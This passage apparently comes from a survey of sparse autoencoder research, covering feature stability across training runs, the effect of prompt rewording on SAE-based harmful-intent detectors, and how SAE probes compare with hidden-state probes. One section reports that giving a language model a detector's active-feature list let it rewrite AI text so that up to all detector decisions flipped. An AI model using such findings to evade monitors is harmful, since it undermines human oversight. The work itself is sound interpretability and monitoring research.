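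These figures may overstate agreement between independent runs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same index number in both SAEs. This would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random directions. Comparisons between Google's Gemma Scope SAEs have the same problem because those SAEs all started from one seed, according to Paulo and Belrose.

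Ghosh and colleagues' main results also lack a comparison between two 500-million-token runs with different seeds, so we don't know how high the match rate could go with more data. It is unclear whether data alone explains the improvement, because the paper describes the number of training steps as fixed but also says that training uses each activation only once. If smaller samples meant fewer steps, some of the improvement came from longer training.

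### Scores that random parts can achieve

Standard scores can't show that an SAE's features are meaningful if they are high even when the SAE has little to learn. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that SAEs can get plausible automatic labels even when the language model's weights are random. One likely reason is that an untrained network still gives each word its own vector, so a feature can respond consistently to one word. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and also found that labels could score well. But the share of stable features fell sharply, so reproducibility distinguished the trained model from the random one, which label scores might not do.

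In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and made part of the SAE random instead. They compared three such baselines with fully trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. The table shows variance explained for JumpReLU SAEs with about 160 active features and an editing score for BatchTopK SAEs. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others.

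| SAE | What remains random | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Decoder directions stay within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of their random start | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | Decoder directions never change | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | Encoder directions never change | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard metrics are not enough to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. Their case is strongest for concept detection. A classifier using the single best feature reached an accuracy of 0.70 with both full training and a frozen decoder, and 0.65 with a frozen encoder. Among 73,728 features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. However, the fully frozen versions did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing.

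The soft-frozen decoder came close to the fully trained SAE on every measure, including label quality (0.88 compared with 0.90). But training can still move its directions away from their random starting points. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in a perpendicular direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The encoder also trains freely, so the SAE may have learned real features.

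Soft-frozen features would still match poorly between seeds. If two of them start from unrelated directions and both move as far as they can towards the same concept, their similarity is only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Something similar may happen in ordinary SAEs, because Korznikov and colleagues observed that the training loss levels off early, while decoder directions are still close to where they started. Two runs could then learn features that detect the same concept but are too different to match.

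### When one direction dominates the hidden state

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that in several models, the features that matter most to the model were less likely than random features to return when the autoencoder was retrained. They ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each feature to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

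Massive activations may explain why a feature that looks important in one training run can be missing from another. These are extremely large values in a few entries of the hidden state at a few tokens. They can make a single direction account for nearly all the variance, and an SAE can reconstruct that direction in many ways. Suppose the hidden state is (10, 0). One feature with direction (1, 0) can reconstruct it with an activation of 10. Two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also reconstruct it, each with an activation of 8.33, because their second components cancel. Removing one of the pair changes the reconstruction to (5, 6.67) or (5, −6.67), so each feature looks very important, although another run may use a different pair.

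TopK does not penalize large activations, so it does not favor using one feature over two. An L1 penalty favors one feature, because the activations add up to 10 with one and 16.7 with two. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that returned after retraining rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction.

Their main remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that returned from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing SAE, the share is 77.5–96% when features partly aligned with the dominant direction are left out of the ranking.

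The problem is serious but limited in scope, since the features that rebuild the dominant direction make up only about 1% of the dictionary and Gemma 2 models were unaffected. Even with the direction removed, only 44% to 68% of all features returned, so massive activations don't explain most seed dependence. The result also depends on how one measures importance. When Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's activations with other non-zero values instead of zero to measure importance, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 features returned even without a remedy, but only 27.5% of Pythia 1.4B's did.

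This finding conflicts less with Gerasimov and colleagues' result on deleting features than it appears to, because they deleted random samples of unstable features, whereas this finding covers only the top of Delisle and Tan's ranking. Delisle and Tan also found that, across the whole dictionary, more important features were slightly more likely to return.

The same dominant direction can inflate reconstruction scores. An SAE on Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

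### Getting runs to agree

Agreement depends heavily on the type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several limits on the number of active features.

| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
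| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

ReLU SAEs had the most features in common across retraining runs but the worst reconstruction. Greater stability doesn't always come with such poor reconstruction. JumpReLU explained as much variance as TopK with k = 80 and had a third as many unstable features, though it used 13 more active features.

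Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more reproducible than TopK, whereas Song and colleagues ranked TopK higher. Their ReLU SAEs had many rarely active features, which lowered the average similarity. Three studies now favour ReLU, including Delisle and Tan's. Delisle and Tan's result covers only the 50 most important ReLU features, of which 95% to 100% returned.

Longer training reduces the share of unstable features, but in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. They also pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the features that returned most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed hidden states almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. This method requires training several SAEs first.

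Another approach is to train SAEs together and reward them for learning similar features. This makes labels easier to transfer between them, but their agreement is no longer independent evidence that the features belong to the model.

### Several maps of one territory

Runs of the same SAE type may also agree because they share that type's assumptions. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Projecting Assumptions* that each activation rule suits concepts with a particular geometry. A single ReLU or JumpReLU feature fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the others. TopK separates concepts by angle and activates the same number of features for every input, however complex the concept.

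Hindupur and colleagues tested SAEs on toy data in which each concept was a cluster of points. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 for one that no straight line could separate. In another test, with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k, the number of features it keeps active, exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. The researchers also designed an SAE for both cases, based on distance to learned reference points. It scored 1 on both clusters in the first test and adapted its number of active features in the second.

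The SAE types also differed on an image model and on a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar. These experiments used concepts that never occur together, so they don't show how large the differences would be in an ordinary language model. But they suggest that a feature found by several SAE types is better supported than one that returns in many runs of the same type.

Paulo and Belrose conclude from this disagreement that an SAE's features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the hidden states, not a complete list of what the model uses. On this view, two SAEs can share few features and both be accurate. Song and colleagues reply that a useful decomposition is more valuable to science when its features are stable.

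The comparison with maps works for claims about a single feature. Anyone can test on new text whether a feature fires on legal citations, regardless of which features other runs produce. The comparison doesn't support claims about the dictionary as a whole, such as how many concepts a layer contains, or that the model lacks a concept because no feature represents it. A second run might well produce a feature for that concept.

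## What unstable features cost a detector or an audit

A feature that switches off after a rewording does harm only if something depended on it. A detector that sums hundreds of features can reach the same decision after half of them have changed, but an auditor who reads a single feature's label has no other evidence to use if that feature changes.

### Which features move when a prompt gets a new frame

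In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma look for features that respond the same way each time a prompt changes in a given manner. Their redistribution sensitivity score (RSS) takes one prompt and one kind of change, and works in four steps:

1. **Measure.** Write five altered versions of the prompt and record how far each feature's activation moves from its value on the original. Both readings come from the same word, so text added in front doesn't spoil the comparison.
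2. **Shortlist.** Average the absolute changes and keep the 400 features with the largest averages.
3. **Filter.** Keep a feature only if it responds to at least four of the five versions and at least 80% of its responses go in the same direction.
4. **Select.** Keep up to 20 of the remaining features, again those with the largest average changes. The mean of their averages is the MeanRSS for that prompt.

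Mei and Ma then hold the selected features and their directions fixed and test them on new versions. On safety prompts, the features moved in the expected direction 88% of the time in Gemma 3 4B and 87% in Llama 3.1 8B. Features selected by size alone did so 82% and 79% of the time, so the filter helps modestly.

A larger survey applied the score to 1,000 prompts and 27 SAEs from eight models, and averaged each of the five readings over up to three versions. The table shows the six kinds of change, with examples for the sentence "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater." The response column gives MeanRSS, scaled so that the six values average 1 for each SAE.

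| Change | Example | Response | Jaccard overlap with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant context | An unrelated sentence about an office window in front | 1.47 | 0.38 |
| Competing task | A note about bicycles to ignore in front | 1.34 | 0.36 |
| Instruction wrapper | A request to restate and answer in front | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| Format wrapper | "Prompt:" in front | 1.16 | 0.38 |
| Punctuation | An extra comma | 0.53 | 0.69 |
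| Word substitution | "Olivia" instead of "Maya" | 0.31 | 0.78 |

On average, added context and wrappers changed the SAE code more than local edits did, in all 27 SAEs and for all 1,000 prompts. A Jaccard overlap of 0.38 means that roughly 45% of the original's active features were no longer active. Replacing Maya with Olivia changes what the sentence reports, but it changed the code much less than putting a wrapper around the sentence did.

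The comparison is somewhat unfair to the SAEs. A frame usually adds more text than a local edit changes, and the hidden state at "theater" may carry little information about who bought the tickets. In Pythia, blocking the model's attention to the added context cut the response to 5–10% of its original size. In that model, at least, the SAE's response mostly reflected a change that the added text had made to the hidden state.

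### Large changes that cancel and small ones that don't

When a prompt changes, a linear detector's score shifts by exactly Σ w_f δ_f, the sum of each feature's weight times its change in activation. Suppose a detector with three features and a threshold of 0 gives a harmful prompt a score of 1.0. The table compares two hypothetical edits.

| Feature | Weight | Change with a wrapper | Contribution | Change with a comma | Contribution |
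|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for instructions | 0.5 | −4.0 | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Polite phrasing | −0.6 | −3.0 | +1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Explosives | 2.0 | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Total | | | 0 | | −1.2 |

The wrapper changes the activations by 7.1 in total but leaves the score at 1.0. The comma changes them by only 0.6 but lowers the score to −0.2, so the detector misses the prompt. If the prompt's score had started at 3.0, the detector would still have caught it despite the comma.

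Mei and Ma defined a repeated failure as a prompt that a detector classified correctly in its original form but misclassified in at least two of ten new versions. On Gemma, MeanRSS ranked these failures with an AUROC of 0.526, barely better than chance. On Llama, a competing task moved the selected features more than twice as far as extra punctuation did, but the two lowered the detector's AUROC by similar amounts, from 0.919 to 0.906 with the competing task and to 0.907 with the punctuation.

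Prediction improves a lot once it takes account of the margin, the distance between the score and the threshold.

| Used to predict repeated failures | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on the original prompt | 0.863 | 0.901 |
| The same, minus the average loss through about 20 RSS features | 0.935 | 0.958 |
| The same, minus the average loss through all features | 0.965 | 0.964 |

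The last row is the original margin minus the average loss over five altered versions, which equals the average margin on those versions. An operator can get it by running the detector on five rewordings and averaging the scores, without examining any features. RSS adds an explanation of which features moved the score. It did less well at two earlier layers of Llama, with AUROCs of 0.905 and 0.806.

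These results come from an offline test with known labels, and the prediction and the failures involved the same six kinds of change. A live monitor receives only one version of a prompt and would have to generate the other versions itself.

A detector's largest weights are a poor guide to what moves its score, which may be the most useful finding for an auditor. The heaviest-weighted features contributed an average of 0.110 to the change in score on Gemma and 0.188 on Llama, while the RSS features contributed 0.240 and 0.370. An auditor who reads only the labels of the top-weighted features would miss much of what happens when a prompt changes.

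Missing harmful prompts was a bigger weakness of these detectors than instability. At thresholds chosen to limit false alarms, they missed 23.3% of unaltered harmful prompts on Gemma and 33.3% on Llama. Altering the prompts changed fewer than one decision in ten.

### SAE features against the hidden state

A detector can be trained directly on the hidden state instead of on SAE features. The SAE computes its code from the hidden state, so the code can't contain information about a concept that the hidden state lacks. The argument for using SAE features is that a few features that already match human concepts might be easier to learn from, especially when the training data are scarce, noisy or unlike the data the detector will later be used on.

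In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE features on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they trained a linear probe on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the hidden state itself, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

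With several SAEs and 113 tasks, some SAE probe will beat the baselines on some task by luck. To guard against this, Kantamneni and colleagues selected the method that did best on validation data and then evaluated it on test data. They tested whether including SAE probes among the available methods improved the test results.

| Condition | What varied | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
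| Ample, balanced data | Nothing | Slightly worse |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
| Distribution shift | Eight tasks with altered test texts | Often worse |

In the last two conditions, validation data would mislead the practitioner, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

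The shifted tests included texts in another language and texts with altered names. The SAE probes might have failed on them because they relied on features that matched the training data by accident, or because the right features stopped firing on the new texts. Kantamneni and colleagues examined the first possibility on three tasks by asking a language model to rank eight features by how relevant their labels were. For detecting the phrase "living room", it ranked "mentions of living rooms" first and a feature for scientific equipment last. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUROC by 0.024 on that task and by 0.052 on another, but they concluded that the third needed all eight. Accidental features therefore explain some of the loss, but the test doesn't show how much of the rest came from relevant features that stopped firing.

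Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in March 2025 on a task closer to safety monitoring, detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training prompts. SAE probes did worse than linear probes on the hidden state, and the team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research because of this and parallel work. According to *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, an unsigned set of notes on the project, the unfamiliar prompts used new jailbreaks, and the linear probes were nearly perfect. The notes also list known problems with SAEs, including frequent misses by features that look interpretable.

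Part of the earlier optimism about SAEs came from comparing them with weak baselines. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels say they found promising results for SAEs several times, but the advantage disappeared when they looked for a stronger baseline.

One result seems at first to contradict this pattern. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on SAE features to tell AI-written text from human text, and compared them with a version of Gemma 2 2B fine-tuned for the same task. The table gives the AUROC on text like the training data and on two collections unlike it.

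| Detector | Familiar text | COLING test set | RAID test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
| SAE features of the original Gemma | 0.971 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| SAE features of the fine-tuned Gemma | 0.995 | 0.831 | 0.917 |

SAE features of the original model held up better on unfamiliar text than the fine-tuned detector did. But SAE features of the fine-tuned model did no better than the detector, which suggests that the benefit came from not fine-tuning. Dugan and colleagues suspect that the original model already represents AI-written text in a form that a linear classifier can separate. If so, a linear probe on its hidden states might do equally well. They didn't test one, so their findings don't overturn the negative results of 2025. They argue for SAE features more because the explanations are readable than because the features improve accuracy.

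### When deleting a feature and rewriting the text disagree

Dugan and colleagues checked those explanations with two interventions. First, they set a feature to zero inside the classifier and recorded how the score changed. Then they gave the feature's label to a language model, asked it to rewrite the document without the property the label described, and ran the detector again. If the label describes what drives the score, both interventions should move the score in the same direction.

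On peer reviews, deleting a feature and rewriting the text to remove it moved the score in the same direction for 89% to 99% of features, depending on the detector. On the more varied COLING texts, this was true for only 60% to 81% of features, and the two changes moved the score in opposite directions for the rest.

A rewrite also changes features it doesn't target, which can explain the reversal. Suppose a feature for numbered lists has a weight of 1 and an activation of 1, so deleting it lowers the score by 1. Rewriting the list as prose reduces the activation by 0.4 but raises ten other features, each with a weight of 0.6, by 0.1 each. The score changes by −0.4 + 10 × 0.1 × 0.6 = +0.2, so the text now looks more like AI writing. In the COLING experiments, the targeted feature moved by 0.25 to 0.63 on a normalised scale, and the other features moved by 0.12 to 0.27 on average. Because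 there are many more of these other features, their combined effect can easily outweigh that of the targeted one.

Better labels didn't reliably solve the problem. Restricting the classifier to features whose labels predicted their activations well increased agreement in four of six comparisons. It reduced agreement in the other two, which used the public SAEs without further training, from 65% to 60% on COLING and from 92% to 89% on peer reviews.

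Saying that a feature caused a decision can therefore mean that the classifier used the feature in its calculation, or that the decision would have been different if the text had lacked the property the feature's label names. Deleting the feature shows how the classifier uses it, and for a linear classifier the answer is exact. A student accused of using AI wants to know whether the essay would have passed without the property, and only changing the text can answer that. This test also needs a control in which the same language model rewrites the passage but keeps the property, to show how much of the change in the classifier's output comes from rewriting alone.

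Publishing readable explanations of a detector's features also gives people instructions for evading it. Dugan and colleagues asked a language model to make AI-written documents look human. With a plain request, it changed at most 8.7% of the detectors' decisions. When they gave it the list of active features and repeated the process three times, it changed 60% to 100%. They take this as evidence that the list covers most of what the detectors use.

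### Features that return after hundreds of paraphrases

The best evidence for stable individual features comes from work that selects them using many controlled examples. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for features tied to the Big Five personality traits in an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. For each trait, they generated 500 pairs of sentences that described opposite reactions to the same situation, such as organising tasks to meet a deadline or putting them off. This gave them two sets of sentences per trait, one for each kind of reaction. A feature became a candidate if it fired on over 20% of the sentences in at least one set and on over 80 more sentences in one set than in the other.

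They then had a language model paraphrase every pair and repeated the count for five chosen features, one per trait. All five passed again. The table shows how many of the 500 sentences each feature fired on. The figures for the original wording are calculated from token statistics that Zhang and colleagues report.

| Trait | High side, original | High side, paraphrased | Low side, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
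| Conscientiousness | 347 | 349 | 20 |
| Extraversion | 429 | 446 | 148 |
| Neuroticism | 322 | 252 | 101 |
| Agreeableness | 202 | 224 | 64 |
| Openness | 234 | 208 | 113 |

These features clearly respond to more than particular words. But the difference between two groups of 500 can be stable even when the feature is unreliable on individual sentences. After paraphrasing, the openness feature missed 58% of the high-openness sentences, and even the extraversion feature missed 11%. The totals also don't show whether a feature fired on paraphrases of the same sentences it had fired on before.

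A feature can pass the contrast test and still have little effect on what the model writes. One conscientiousness feature fired on 88.4% of high-side sentences and 9.6% of low-side ones, yet adding or subtracting its direction left the model's answers practically unchanged. Three psychologists reviewed the effects of 723 candidate features and accepted only 138. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept a feature only if the model's answers shifted steadily as they varied its strength. The five features they chose still differed widely in their effects on a personality test. Steering with the neuroticism feature moved the model's neuroticism score from 0.21 to 0.44 in one direction and to 0.10 in the other, while steering with the openness feature moved its openness score from 0.52 to 0.54 in one direction and left it at 0.52 in the other.

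The chosen conscientiousness feature also shows why it matters where in the text a monitor reads a feature. Almost all of its strongest activations fell on full stops, so a monitor that skipped punctuation would detect almost nothing. The feature rarely fired on low-conscientiousness sentences, which also end in full stops, so it isn't just detecting punctuation. The model may summarise the sentence at the full stop.

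### Uses that tolerate misses

A researcher looking for ideas can accept a feature that misses most cases, because the ideas are tested separately afterward. Dugan and colleagues describe work by Movva and colleagues (2025), who used SAE features to suggest what distinguishes one class of texts from another. One suggestion was that news gets more engagement when it mentions surprise or shock.

Suppose 30% of popular headlines and 10% of others express surprise, and a feature detects 40% of these cases in each group. It fires on 12% of the popular headlines and 4% of the others, so the threefold difference remains. The comparison becomes misleading if the miss rate differs between the groups. Suppose a topic appears in 30% of both English and Serbian texts, but the feature misses 7% of the English cases and 30% of the Serbian ones. It then fires on about 28% of the English texts and 21% of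 the Serbian texts, and a researcher could mistake the gap for a difference in subject matter.

The peer-review detectors are a good example of useful exploration. All of them were almost perfect, so Dugan and colleagues suspected that the dataset was too easy. The feature labels pointed to formatting quirks. One feature, for double colons after bold section headings, fired on 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. A text search can confirm such a pattern, and the feature's reliability then no longer matters.

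SAEs may not be necessary even here. Kantamneni and colleagues also used them to find accidental correlations and poor-quality data, but then got similar results with simple methods without an SAE.

### What an audit should report

The checks an audit needs depend on what it claims.

| Claim | Evidence to report |
|---|---|
| The feature detects a concept | Miss and false-alarm rates on texts that people chose without looking at the feature, including paraphrases, with separate figures for each language and format in use |
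| The detector is reliable | The share of decisions that change when the text is reworded, and the accuracy of a hidden-state probe trained and tested on the same data |
| The feature caused a decision | The effects of deleting the feature and of rewriting the text, plus the effect of a rewrite that keeps the property |
| The finding applies to the deployed model | The same error rates on the exact weights in use, after any compression or fine-tuning |
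| The model lacks a concept | Results from SAEs trained with other random seeds, and from a probe on the hidden states |

Auditors should also report the SAE, layer and token positions they used, because changing any of these can change the result.

The number of test texts limits how strong a claim about a feature's reliability can be. A feature with miss rate m fires on all of n independent texts with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. With ten texts, a feature that misses 26% of cases has a 5% chance of firing on all of them. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 texts with no misses. Ten rewordings of one prompt don't count as ten independent texts, so Mei and Ma calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts together with all their variants.
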